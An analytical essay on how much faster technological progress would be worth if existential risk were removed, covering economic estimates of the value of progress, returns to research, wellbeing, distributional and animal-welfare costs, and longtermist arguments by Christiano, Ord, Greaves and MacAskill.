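# The value of technological progress apart from its risks, and the case for investing in safety first

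## What does it mean to judge progress apart from its risks?

Technological progress is the growth of what people know how to make and do. Over the past two centuries, together with scientific, economic and political change, it has lengthened lives and raised living standards across most of the world. It has also produced nuclear weapons, and it may produce something worse, such as an engineered virus or an artificial intelligence that its makers cannot control. Whether humanity should want faster progress is therefore hard to answer with a plain yes or no, because that answer would combine a judgement about the benefits with a judgement about the dangers.

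Judging progress apart from its risks means asking whether faster progress would be desirable, and how much it would be worth, if no technology could ever destroy humanity or permanently cripple it. The answer matters even to people who think the real world is very dangerous, because the value of faster progress is what they give up when they go slowly for safety's sake.

### Where the question comes from

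*Astronomical Waste* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argues that an advanced civilization could support vast numbers of happy people around other stars, so every year of delay means good lives that nobody gets to live. The paper still concludes that safety should come before speed.

Interest in speeding up progress for its own sake got a name in July 2019, when the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, called in *The Atlantic* for a new discipline of "Progress Studies". By progress they meant the mix of economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organizational advances behind modern living standards. They complained that no broad intellectual movement was trying to speed it up, in a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *We need a new science of progress* (2019). Such a movement soon formed, and Collison keeps a list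 of what followed, including an online magazine and a newsletter by the economist Matt Clancy.

With AI, the question has since become a dispute about what companies should do in the near term. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that on November 30 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic was delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. The same day Sam Altman of OpenAI called for limits on how far AI may outstrip people, while also saying it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The forecaster Eli Lifland wants to go further than either of them. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls for a pause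 in AI research and development as soon as possible.

### Three claims that people run together

People often conflate three claims when they argue about progress. The mildest is that progress is better than standing still. A stronger one is that faster progress is better than slower progress. The third is about priorities, and holds that extra money and effort should go into making technology safe before making it arrive sooner. A person can hold any one of these and reject the other two.

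Someone can prefer progress to stasis without wanting it to go faster. The philosopher Toby Ord comes close to this position in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). Ord questions the case for speeding up progress, because doing so might also bring humanity's end forward, but adds that this does not directly undermine the claim that progress is better than stasis. A more everyday concern, social stability, can lead to the same position. Some people argue that societies are most stable when their economies grow by 3 to 5 percent a year. If they are right, Ord points out, a push for growth is good when growth is 2 percent but may be bad when it is 5 percent.

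It is coherent to want speed without wanting progress, though it sounds odder. A person might think that humanity would have done best to stop at the technology of 1930, but that nobody can stop progress now. If the next few decades are dangerous and calmer ones lie beyond, that person may well want to get through the dangerous ones quickly.

The claim that safety should come first is also independent of how valuable further progress would be. Someone who expects nothing good from new inventions can still want safety work to protect what already exists. People who want faster progress can reject safety work because they think catastrophe is too unlikely to justify it, or that spending on it wouldn't reduce the risk.

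People combine these claims in different ways. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom treats the earlier arrival of technology as enormously valuable and safety as even more valuable. Amodei values progress highly, puts safety ahead of speed, and for now wants developers to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his essay making that case, opens with the hope that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls a father who died of an illness that became curable a few years later.

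These claims should be kept apart because they need different evidence. Historians can show that past progress made lives longer and freer, which is a strong reason to prefer progress to stasis. It is a much weaker reason to want the next century's inventions a year early because, as Ord stresses, we can't learn from the historical record whether progress will also shorten humanity's future. And it barely helps in deciding where to spend the next million dollars.

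### Splitting the value of the future in two

The thought experiment removes existential risk, so that term needs an exact definition. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) introduced it for threats that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A virus that killed everyone would qualify. Existential risk is wider than the risk of extinction, however, because it would also include a worldwide tyranny so entrenched that no later generation could undo it.

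With that in hand, the value of the future splits into two factors:

expected value of the future ≈ S × V

Here S is the probability that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe, and V is how good the future will be, on average, if it does. "Expected value" means the average over possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, derives the formula in *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) from a sum of two terms, one for survival and one for catastrophe. The second term drops out because a future after an existential catastrophe is worth next to nothing compared with survival. The formula also leaves out everything that happens before 2100, which Forethought counts separately. This omission matters to anyone who cares mainly about people alive now, who would have to add the near-term benefits back in.

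To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose S is 0.80 and V is 100 on the present course, and a faster course would raise V by 5 percent.

| Course | S | V | S × V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present course | 0.80 | 100 | 80 |
| Present speed, no existential risk | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| Faster, no existential risk | 1.00 | 105 | 105 |
| Present speed, somewhat safer | 0.84 | 100 | 84 |
| Faster, and somewhat riskier | 0.76 | 105 | 79.8 |

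Setting S to one isolates the value of speed, which is 5 units in this example. Holding speed fixed and changing S isolates the value of safety, which is 4 units for four percentage points of extra survival. The last row combines the two effects. The faster course is clearly better in a safe world, but here it comes out slightly worse than the present one because it lowers survival by four percentage points. The two courses break even at an S of about 0.762 (80 divided by 105), so the faster course is worth taking only if it adds less than about 3.8 percentage points of risk.

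The formula can mislead because V depends on far more than speed. It also depends on how fairly people share what they have, what they value and how they govern themselves, so isolating the effect of speed means holding all of these constant. Forethought is mainly interested in these other factors. It suggests, for illustration, that S might be 80 percent while V is only 10 percent of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. One more percentage point of V would then be worth eight times as much as one more point of S, since the first gain is multiplied by 0.8 and the second by 0.1. The possible improvements in V may have nothing to do with speed.

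S and V can also be correlated. Forethought gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, the risk of catastrophe is 2 percent and the future would reach 19 percent of its best possible value. If it is badly run, the risk is 38 percent and the future would reach only 1 percent. The averages are a 20 percent risk and a 10 percent future. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 percent chance that the world is badly run and there was less to save. The rescued future is therefore worth 1.9 percent on average, about a fifth of the 10 percent average. The gain from removing existential risk depends on which worlds were in danger, so it can't be calculated by multiplying the average risk by the average future.

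Humanity can also influence S. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to picturing AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because the size of the risk depends on how developers build the technology and how societies govern it. In this report, safety research means work meant to raise S by lowering the chance that a technology causes catastrophe, while capability research means work that makes the technology more capable. Finding ways to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals its designers intended is safety research, while making the same system better at chemistry is capability research. Developing lamps whose far-ultraviolet light kills airborne germs is also safety research. People often hope that AI safety research will outpace capability research, and Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* broadly endorses this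 goal.

Under the definition, giving up further technology for good would itself be an existential catastrophe if humanity could achieve far more than it has so far. Ord holds this view, which Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes alongside Bostrom's definitions. Setting S to one therefore rules out a permanent standstill, so the thought experiment can compare speeds of progress but cannot test whether progress is better than stopping forever.

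### The harms that remain

A world without existential risk would still be far from safe. Bostrom's 2002 paper contrasts existential risks with "endurable" ones, which humanity can recover from or find ways to cope with. Such a world would still face the risk of car accidents, industrial disasters such as Chernobyl and Bhopal, severe recessions, moderate global warming, and even a world war fought with conventional weapons.

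Judging progress apart from its existential risks still means counting harms such as job loss and pollution. A new machine can ruin a town whose factory it replaces without threatening the species. The Consilience Project's *Development in Progress* describes a farming innovation that allowed the world to grow much more food but had far-reaching side effects on human health and the environment. Some of the remaining harms could even be permanent. Convergence Analysis would reserve the word "existential" for the loss of the vast majority of humanity's potential, so a disaster that permanently destroyed a tenth of that potential would not qualify.

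All these harms belong in V, where they count against the benefits, and the set-up doesn't guarantee that the benefits outweigh them. Faster progress could make some of the harms worse, since workers have less time to retrain if their trade disappears in five years rather than thirty.

Bostrom sets existential risks apart from technology's other harms because people can deal with the others by trial and error. Engineers redesign a reactor after an accident, and legislators tighten the rules after a chemical leak. This usual way of making technology safer, waiting for failures and then fixing them, does not work for existential risks because nobody learns from an existential catastrophe.

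### What "faster" means, and for whom

Faster progress can mean two things. The first is a one-off advance, a temporary burst that leaves everything a fixed time ahead of where it would have been. For example, a year of unusually good research might bring every later medicine forward by twelve months. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, Clancy compares this to a runner who sprints briefly, returns to the old pace and stays ahead of where that pace alone would have led. If American income per person grew by 2.1 percent instead of 2 percent for one year, then returned to 2 percent growth, Americans would remain about 0.1 percent richer than without the burst.

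A lasting speed-up raises the rate of progress. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* gives the example of a society that achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. Let v(t) be how good things are at time t on the default course. A one-off advance of one year replaces v(t) with v(t + 1), so the lead is always one year. Ord's speed-up replaces it with v(1.01t), so the lead grows over time.

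Cowen and Collison were describing lasting differences in growth rates when they wrote that children end up 35 percent better off than their parents if living standards improve by 1 percent a year, and about two and a half times as well off at 3 percent. Lasting speed-ups may be rarer than they look. Farming sped up human progress enormously, but it arose independently in at least five parts of the world. Ord concludes that whoever invented it first probably made only a one-off advance, bringing forward something that would have happened anyway.

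The value of progress also depends on two questions, one about time and one about people. Pure time preference means valuing a benefit less just because it comes later, as when a child prefers one treat now to two tomorrow. Economists also discount future money for reasons other than impatience. People may be richer later, so an extra dollar would help them less, or they may not live to collect it. Ord rejects pure time preference, as most moral philosophers do, and cites experiments in which people choosing on behalf of others, including future generations, were roughly indifferent to timing. The case for speed need not depend on impatience, because if life keeps improving, advancing progress can increase the total good as well as bring it sooner.

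The question about people is whether the lives of those who might never be born count. On an impersonal view, they do. If everyone alive chose to have no children and lived a long, contented life, the world would still have lost all the happy generations that could have followed. On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist, or will exist anyway, matter, so the absence of those generations would not be a loss. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for the second view: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Thornley notes in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* that such views typically imply that, other things being equal, nobody ever has a duty to create extra people. The choice between the two views affects both how bad extinction would be and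 why faster progress matters. A cure that arrives ten years early helps patients who would otherwise have died waiting for it, and that benefit counts whether or not anyone is born afterwards.

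## What would safe, faster progress be worth to people living now and soon?

In April 2026 Clancy valued a small burst of progress at $1.2 trillion, counting both higher incomes and longer lives. The burst is the one described earlier, a single year of 2.1 percent growth instead of 2 percent. The extra growth is a twentieth of a normal year's, so it amounts to a one-off advance of about 18 days.

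### Pricing eighteen days

American output per person is about $90,000 a year, so an extra 0.1 percent would raise annual income by $90 per person, or $30.6 billion across 340 million people in the first year. The gain persists because later inventions build on a slightly more advanced base. The average American is about 40 and might retire at 65, so they would earn the extra $90 for 25 years. Across the population, that adds up to $765 billion.

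The same logic applies to health. American life expectancy has tended to rise by about 0.1 years every year, so a year of 5 percent faster progress would add another 0.005 years, or 1.8 days per person. To price those days, Clancy uses the value of a statistical life, the sum that people or governments will pay to avert one expected death. Economists derive it from payments tied to small changes in risk, such as the extra wages for dangerous jobs. The US health department's figures for a single year of life run from $282,000 to $1.5 million. The health gain alone would therefore be worth $1,410 per person, or $479 billion nationally, at the lowest figure and about $2.5 trillion nationally at the highest.

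Clancy calls this a ballpark calculation and lists its shortcuts. It leaves out population changes and everyone not yet born. It also holds the gain at $90 a year, although 0.1 percent of income would rise as incomes grow, and it doesn't discount later benefits. The last two shortcuts roughly offset each other. With 2 percent growth, the income gain comes to about $980 billion over 25 years, and a 2 percent discount rate brings it back to $765 billion.

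*What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), published by Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder that employs Clancy, fills these gaps with a fuller model. It projects the country's path over 300 years, with and without the burst. As Clancy explains in *What is progress worth?*, the model then calculates the cash payment that would leave people as well off in each year as the extra progress would. The burst is worth the sum that, invested today at market interest rates, would fund all those payments. Users can change the interest rate, the growth rate, the gain in life expectancy and the value of a year of life. With the default settings, the answer is again $1.2 trillion, but this match only weakly confirms the simple version, because counting later generations raises the figure and discounting lowers it.

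Neither version subtracts the harm from pollution or from economic change that breaks up communities. The economist Daniel Susskind told the NZ Herald that both are among the harms of growth. The total is large mainly because so many people share it. It comes to about $3,660 per American, spread over decades.

Krier (2026) cites this estimate to argue against pausing AI development, pointing to the poverty that would persist and the patients who would die waiting for delayed medicines, and concludes that anyone who wants to delay technology needs strong evidence. The estimate does show that delay would mean large losses. But Clancy's calculation leaves out catastrophe, so it doesn't measure the benefit of a pause.

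### Can money buy faster progress?

The $1.2 trillion is only useful to a government or a donor if spending can actually produce the extra growth. Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimate what research returns to society as a whole, including the firms that copy an invention and the customers who use it. They imagine that the United States stops all research for one year and then resumes with exactly the same projects. The country saves a year's research budget, and every later level of productivity arrives a year late. A year of research therefore buys a year's growth, kept forever:

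benefit-cost ratio = (g / r) / (x / y)

The ratio of benefits to spending is (g / r) / (x / y), where g is the yearly growth that research produces, r is the discount rate, and x / y is research spending as a share of national income. With growth of 1.8 percent, a discount rate of 5 percent, and spending of 2.7 percent of national income, the ratio is 13.3, so each dollar of research brings about $13 in benefits.

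That is probably too high, because new ideas often pay off only after firms buy new equipment to use them. In Marginal Revolution's *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020), a wider measure of cost cuts the ratio to 5.3. Other adjustments, such as counting health benefits that national income omits, raise it. ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank that favors innovation, puts the resulting range at $4 to $20 per dollar. But the method assumes that research and related investment cause the growth. It also gives the average return on all research, while a government deciding whether to spend more needs to know the return on the next dollar.

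*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) estimates the effect of public research funding on productivity. Budgets and productivity can move together for many reasons, so Fieldhouse and Mertens examined every major postwar change in research funding at five American agencies, including NASA and the National Institutes of Health. They kept the changes that were largely unexpected and had little to do with the state of the economy, then tracked business productivity between 1948 and 2021. When extra civilian funding raised the government's stock of research by 1 percent, productivity eventually rose by about 0.2 percent. They estimate that a dollar of civilian research capital adds $1.40 to $2.10 to output each year, before subtracting for knowledge that goes out of date. They found no clear gain from military research within 15 years.

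These returns look almost too high, and a later paper, Fieldhouse and Mertens's *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (2025), compares them with other economists' estimates of 67 percent a year for all American research and 55 percent for private research. Together those estimates imply a return of about 81 percent for government research, roughly half of what the budget study found for civilian government research. A very low return on military research could explain the gap, but Fieldhouse and Mertens warn that the methods aren't strictly comparable and that past averages may not hold in future. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), a review of the field, reports little consensus on how large the benefits are. It seems safe to conclude that research pays for itself several times over, but not to rely on any particular multiple.

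Timing matters more for people alive today. In the budget study, the productivity gains became clear only 8 to 15 years after the money was approved. If Clancy's $90 a year started ten years late, the average American would receive it for 15 working years instead of 25, and the income gain would fall from $765 billion to $459 billion.

The health half of the estimate also assumes that better medicine is the main reason Americans live longer. Jason Buxbaum and colleagues tested something close to this in *Health Affairs* in 2020. They examined what had changed for the causes of death that mattered most between 1990 and 2015, when American life expectancy rose by 3.3 years. They credited the largest share of the gain, 44 percent, to public health, which includes the decline in smoking, 35 percent to drugs, and 13 percent to other medical care. Some public health measures also involve new technology,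 but if only the 48 percent from drugs and medical care counts, Clancy's $479 billion falls to about $230 billion.

### Faster ideas, slower tests

Researchers can now study what happens when AI sharply speeds up one part of science. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of 637 American and British scientists with about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized scientific models. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. Those who saved time saved just under seven hours a week on average and put most of it back into research, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026).

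Discoveries did not obviously speed up to match. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research over the past two years, such as running physical experiments and collecting data, and 41 percent had a bigger backlog of untested hypotheses. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 46 percent of those who save time spend more than a quarter of the saved time verifying what the AI produced. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but someone has to make a predicted protein in a laboratory and test it in a living system.

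Speeding up one stage of research has a limited benefit if the other stages stay slow. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, two to find a promising molecule and eight to test it. An AI that made the first stage ten times faster would save 1.8 years. Even if it made that stage instant, patients would still wait eight years for testing.

Google and Google DeepMind, which sell AI, helped run the survey, and recruitment through online panels may have drawn in too many keen users. Codreanu also told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the team didn't measure how good the untested hypotheses were. If they were weak, leaving them untested would be no loss. In *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), 98 percent of the scientists who responded to a survey expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. They may be right, but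 for now the evidence that AI saves time is much better than the evidence that it brings cures forward.

### Does more income make people happier?

Even if progress arrives, more income may do little for happiness. The economist Richard Easterlin pointed out in 1974 that richer Americans reported being happier than poorer ones, yet Americans as a whole had not become happier over decades of growth. One explanation is that people compare themselves with their neighbors, so they don't feel better off when everyone's income rises. Another is that they get used to what they have.

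*The Engine of Progress*, an essay from the progress movement, gives the common reply that richer countries are generally happier. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers compared many countries in 2008 and found that each doubling of income comes with about the same rise in reported wellbeing, with no income level at which the gains stop. They acknowledged that the United States was an exception. Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor replied in 2020 that happiness does not rise faster in countries whose incomes grow faster over the long run.

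In 2023, Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers found that, in a large sample of working Americans, happiness kept rising with income for most people but leveled off at around $100,000 a year for an unhappy minority. But this compares people with one another at one time, and Easterlin never denied that richer people tend to be happier in such comparisons. Whether a whole country gets happier as its economy grows is still in dispute.

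If extra income added nothing to American wellbeing, Clancy's estimate would be much smaller, but the health gain would remain, and 1.8 more days of life for each of 340 million people adds up to 1.7 million years. The objection that income doesn't improve wellbeing is weakest where people are poor. *The Case for Economic Growth as the Path to Better Human Wellbeing* (Pritchett, 2024) compares countries on poverty, material basics and wider measures of social progress, and argues that high income per person is in practice both necessary and sufficient for a high level of material wellbeing. A family that becomes able to afford clean water is better off even if it doesn't report being happier in a survey.

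### Who gains, and who loses a job

The value of Clancy's income gain also depends on who receives it. *28 Thoughts on Abundance and Growth*, a statement of principles from the Abundance and Growth Fund, the Coefficient Giving program where Clancy works, acknowledges that change usually has winners and losers, and that an extra $1,000 means more to someone earning $30,000 than to someone earning $300,000. On the logarithmic view of wellbeing, it means ten times as much. So if the whole gain went to people earning $300,000, it would do only about 30 percent as much good as if it went to people earning the average of $90,000, and the $765 billion would be worth roughly $230 billion.

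Workers whose jobs disappear can lose a great deal. In a 1993 study, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who left struggling firms in the 1980s lost, on average, about a quarter of their former earnings over the long term. Not all of those firms struggled because of technology, but workers replaced by machines also have skills that no longer earn their old wage.

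ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025) answers that two centuries of great technological advances have not led to widespread job losses or instability. This is a reasonable claim about total employment over the long run, but it doesn't help the Pennsylvania workers, who were a small part of the total. A better reply is that national income already includes their lost wages, so a $90 average gain is what remains after subtracting them. The country could in principle compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Whether to do so is a political choice, which faster change makes more urgent.

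Growth does more good when it favors the poor, but Pritchett argues in *The case for sustained, rapid, inclusive-enough economic growth* that growth tilted toward the rich can still do a lot if enough of it reaches everyone else. Pritchett proposes measuring how each tenth of the population fares and how much child mortality falls as a result.

### Animals

People eat more meat as they get richer, and industrial farming has made meat cheap by keeping animals in crowded confinement. World meat production has grown about fivefold since the early 1960s, roughly twice as fast as the human population. Anyone who thinks the suffering of farm animals matters has to count this against growth, and Clancy's calculation doesn't include it.

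How much it would subtract depends on how heavily one weighs an animal's life. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1 percent rise in income raises meat eating by 0.3 percent. Americans slaughter roughly ten billion land animals a year, nearly all of them chickens, so an extra 0.1 percent of income would mean about three million more each year, or 75 million over 25 years. To cancel $1.2 trillion, each of those lives would have to count as a harm of $16,000. A chicken raised for meat lives about six weeks, and six weeks of human life are worth about $32,000 at the lowest official value for a year of life. So the objection succeeds if a chicken's six weeks are about half as bad as six weeks of ordinary human life are good. Most people would put the figure far lower, though someone who gives equal weight to equal suffering and believes these chickens suffer intensely might not.

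Technology could also reduce the harm to farmed animals, for instance through meat grown from cells. But a general speed-up also brings ways to pack more birds into a shed, which would hurt them.

### Time to adjust

Laws, professions and moral habits may change more slowly than machines. A discussion of AI published by O'Reilly describes adaptation as the slowest stage in the spread of a new technology, because whole industries have to reorganize and laws sometimes have to change. If legislators always need ten years to catch up with an invention, a society whose technology advances twice as fast will have twice as many inventions that its laws have not caught up with at any moment.

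This worry is serious for a lasting speed-up but minor for Clancy's burst, which leaves legislators 18 fewer days. Growth may also help institutions adapt. The Abundance and Growth Fund holds that people who live through fast, widely shared growth are less inclined to see one person's gain as another's loss, and that this leads to better policies. The Fund exists to promote growth, and states this as a belief. *Restoring Human Progress*, from CISL, a Cambridge sustainability institute, finds that growth is associated with belief in the future over 20 years or more but hardly at all over a few years. If optimism improves institutions, it may come too late to help with the first shocks.

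### The generations that pay first

Manheim (2026), in *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, accepts that technology has made people better off in the long run but argues that those who lived through the largest changes were mostly harmed. Early farmers had more food in total but suffered worse diets, more disease and larger wars, and Manheim puts the recovery about ten thousand years later. In Britain's industrial towns, death rates rose in the mid-1800s, especially among children, and the bad period lasted closer to a century.

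Manheim allows for a large exception. Vaccines, sanitation, infection control, refrigerators and washing machines, which meet needs directly, helped people almost at once and went on helping. Inventions that change how people produce things or organize themselves tend to strengthen those who already have power, and ordinary people may wait a long time for their share of the benefits. Manheim expects AI to follow the second pattern, and gives two-to-one odds that, even if advanced AI turns out well by 2040, people will widely agree that it did more harm than good for a time.

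The evidence is thin, resting mainly on two cases. Manheim discloses that he found further ones by asking ChatGPT, which named harms only after a leading question. Readers objected that electricity and the telegraph spread with far less misery, and that crowded cities had been deadly since Roman times. Still, the industrial towns are a counterexample to the idea that people alive during a technological revolution can expect to benefit from it.

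Whether they would have been better off with slower progress depends on what ended the bad period. If better machines and higher wages ended it, faster progress would have brought relief sooner. If it took new sewers and public health laws, faster industrial growth would have packed more people into dirty towns before those remedies came. London's experience partly supports the second explanation, since the city was still building its sewers two decades after the physician John Snow traced cholera to contaminated water in 1854.

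### Where the case is strongest

The case for safe acceleration is strongest for medicine. A treatment that works helps the patient directly, whether or not higher income makes people happier, and even Manheim regards such inventions as good from the start. If we set Clancy's income gains at zero and credit medicine with only 48 percent of the increase in lifespan, an 18-day lead is still worth about $230 billion, or nearly $680 per American. People in poor countries also stand to gain a great deal, since extra income helps those with the least the most, but only once the technology reaches them at a price they can pay.

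For everyone else, the case depends more on the kind of progress and who shares in it. It is weakest for workers whose trades are about to vanish, and for people who live through a reorganization of the whole economy before governments have adapted. It also varies with age, because the benefits of research funded today should begin to appear in about a decade and then grow for several more. A child born this year has time to benefit from both better medicine and higher pay throughout a career, while a 75-year-old may not live to see either.

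## Does arriving sooner matter in the very long run?

The benefits counted so far go to people alive now and to their children. On an impersonal view, people who live ten thousand years from now count just as much, and there may be far more of them. But it is much less obvious that they gain anything from a burst of progress today. If Alexander Fleming had discovered penicillin in 1938 instead of 1928, many people who survived would have died, but the delay would probably not affect anyone's health in the year 12,000.

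### Christiano's argument

In *How useful is “Progress”?* (2013), Paul Christiano argued that speeding up progress changes how soon humanity arrives but not where it is going, so it does little good unless one is in a hurry. He gave a fuller version of the argument in 2014, in response to academics, philanthropists and engineers who often told him that because progress has made life much better and should continue to do so, anything that adds to it is very valuable.

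Christiano accepts this for people living in the next hundred years, and perhaps the next five hundred, but disagrees about everyone who comes later. He thinks most people underestimate how much growth benefits people in that earlier period, and he dislikes being on the other side of the argument.

The past association between technological progress and better lives is a good guide to the future only while its cause continues to operate. That cause is well understood. Better technology improves life this year and makes still better technology possible next year. The second effect must eventually stop, because growth runs into physical limits. At 2 percent a year, an economy grows by a factor of about 10^86 in ten thousand years. The galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support more than 10^16 economies the size of today's. (Christiano relies on a calculation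 of this kind by the economist Robin Hanson.) Yet ten thousand years is a short time for a species, which typically lasts about a million.

Once progress has leveled off, people live in what Christiano calls a "saturated" world, and reaching that world earlier doesn't improve the lives of the people who live in it later. He imagines magically replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. The nineteenth century would have been a lot more pleasant, but in the long run all the same things would happen, a hundred years sooner. He thinks the long run could change if people solved problems at a different rate relative to the rate at which they create them.

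Christiano says that he could have made the same argument in 1500, and that nothing since then counts against it. That is true, but historical evidence cannot favor his view over the optimistic one either, because the two make different predictions only after quality of life stops rising. The argument depends instead on the physical limits and what follows from them.

### Crises, and who causes them

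Progress today might still help distant descendants if humanity will one day face a crisis whose outcome depends on how advanced humanity is by then. Christiano replies that people cause nearly all such crises themselves, by inventing things. Faster progress gives them better tools for coping but brings the crises forward at almost the same rate, so they are about as well prepared for each one as before. He finds it equally unconvincing that progress might stop in a given year, such as 2100, with the level reached by then determining everything afterwards, because the timing of anything likely to stop progress would depend on what people do rather than on a fixed date.

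A fast-growing society might work better and so handle each crisis better. Christiano finds this interesting but speculative, because it is easy to confuse being rich with getting rich quickly. If wealth makes people more cooperative, a slow-growing society will be just as cooperative once it is equally rich. Faster growth would help only if the speed itself had a good effect, and such an effect is very hard to find in the historical record.

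Readers pressed Christiano on threats whose timing doesn't depend on technological progress, such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and visitors from another star. He put their combined chance at less than 0.01 percent a year. One reader replied that this was large enough to matter. If progress continues for another thousand years, a yearly risk of 0.01 percent means nearly a 10 percent chance that one of these events will happen while humanity's level of technology still matters.

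Christiano replied, and the reader agreed, that the thousand years make no difference. If the yearly risk stays constant until technology can remove it, reaching that point a year early spares humanity one year's risk, at most 0.01 percent, whether the wait is a century or ten millennia. The true figure is probably lower, since Ord takes the fossil record to show that natural extinction risk is below 1 in 1,000 per century, a tenth of Christiano's ceiling. Natural risks such as asteroids can also be reduced directly. On this model, cutting next year's natural risk by 1 percent does about as much good as 1 percent more progress next year, and it is probably far cheaper, because the world spends so little on those risks compared with growth.

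Another reader raised a stronger objection. If the conditions of 2016 arrive in 2015, humanity trades a year of twenty-first-century life for a year of saturated life, which may be much better. Christiano replied that starting a year earlier would add only a very small fraction to the resources humanity could ever reach. Both were right, as some simple mathematics shows.

### Value as the area under a curve

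Ord draws humanity's future as a curve. Its height, v(t), is the value of life t years from now, measured per year, and it stops at the end time, τ. The value of the whole future, V, is the area under the curve:

V = ∫ v(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = τ

This method works on any view that lets us add up value year by year. The height could stand for total happiness minus suffering, or it could include fairness, knowledge or art. It doesn't work if what matters is the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, because that average isn't a sum of yearly amounts.

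A one-off advance of one year shifts the curve a year to the left. Let A be the value of the coming year, B the value of everything after it up to the original end, and C the value of one more year after that end, had humanity been able to go on. The area under the original curve, which is the value of the default future, is A + B.

Suppose first that the end time is fixed, meaning that humanity ends on a date that progress doesn't change. After the advance, people skip the stage they would have gone through in the coming year, live through B, and still have a year left before the end. Their future is worth B + C, so the advance changes its value by

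C − A ≈ v(τ) − v(0)

which is roughly the final year's value minus the present year's.

Now suppose that the end time depends on progress, meaning that humanity ends when it reaches a certain stage of development. The simplest example is an invention that kills everyone soon after somebody discovers it. The advance brings that discovery forward by a year, so the year left over at the end disappears. The future is worth only B, and the change is

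−A ≈ −v(0)

The advance has cost humanity a year at the present level and given nothing in return.

Suppose, for example, that v(t) = 1 + 0.1t for 100 years, so that a year of life is worth 1 unit today and 11 units a century from now. The coming year is worth 1.05 because things improve during it, and an extra year at the end would be worth 11.05.

| Course | Years lived | Total value | Change |
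|---|---|---|---|
| No advance | 100 | 600 | |
| One year ahead, fixed end | 100 | 610 | +10 |
| One year ahead, progress-dependent end | 99 | 598.95 | −1.05 |

The last row shows a loss even though life is better in each of the 99 years than it would have been on the same date without the advance. Every level of value that people enjoy in those years would have come anyway. Ord compares this to skipping a good early song on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

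The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill had stated both results in 2019, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, though the progress-dependent case appears only in a footnote. Ord adds that small delays have the opposite effect of small advances. Getting a year ahead would mean losing the present year, so falling a year behind adds another year like it.

Suppose progress in the same example runs 1 percent faster permanently. The future gains 5 units if its end date is fixed. If the end date depends on progress, humanity passes through every stage 1 percent faster and loses about 1 percent of the future's total value, or 5.9 units. This loss grows with the length of the future, while the loss from a one-off advance is always the value of one present year.

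### A large gain that is a tiny share

The formula for a fixed end doesn't depend on the length of the future or the shape of the curve in between, which is why Christiano and his reader could both be right. Suppose value per year climbs steadily from 1 to 100 over the next thousand years, then stays at 100 until a fixed end a million years from now. Getting a year ahead gains 99 units, as much as 99 years like the present one. But the whole future is worth about 100 million units, so the gain is only about one part in a million.

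It also matters that those 99 units all go to people who live during the thousand-year climb. The advance can be described as swapping a year worth 1 for an extra year worth 100, but in calendar terms it makes each year of the climb about 0.1 units better than it would have been. After that the two curves coincide, so nobody on the plateau is any better off, which is what Christiano said about distant descendants.

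Arriving a year sooner brings a larger gain in absolute terms if the plateau is higher. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* considers a civilization spread across the Milky Way, with 10^17 people whose lives are ten times as good as today's. One extra year of that civilization would be worth more than a hundred thousand times as much as the entire lives of everyone alive today. If instead the population stays about the same size and people's capacity for wellbeing doesn't change, Greaves and MacAskill expect wellbeing to level off within a few thousand years and the gain to be modest. In both cases, a one-year advance is a similarly small share of a long future.

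The share would be large only if value kept growing exponentially until the end. At 2 percent growth a year, a one-year advance would make every later year, and so the whole future, 2 percent more valuable. In *Summary thread Essays on Longtermism chapters*, Ord accepts that advances could compete with reducing existential risk in such a world, but calls such growth unlikely over the very long run. A civilization spreading through space at a steady speed would fill an expanding sphere, so its resources would grow with the cube of time. If value grows in step with those resources, the final year is worth four times the average year, and a one-year advance over a million years would add about four parts in a million.

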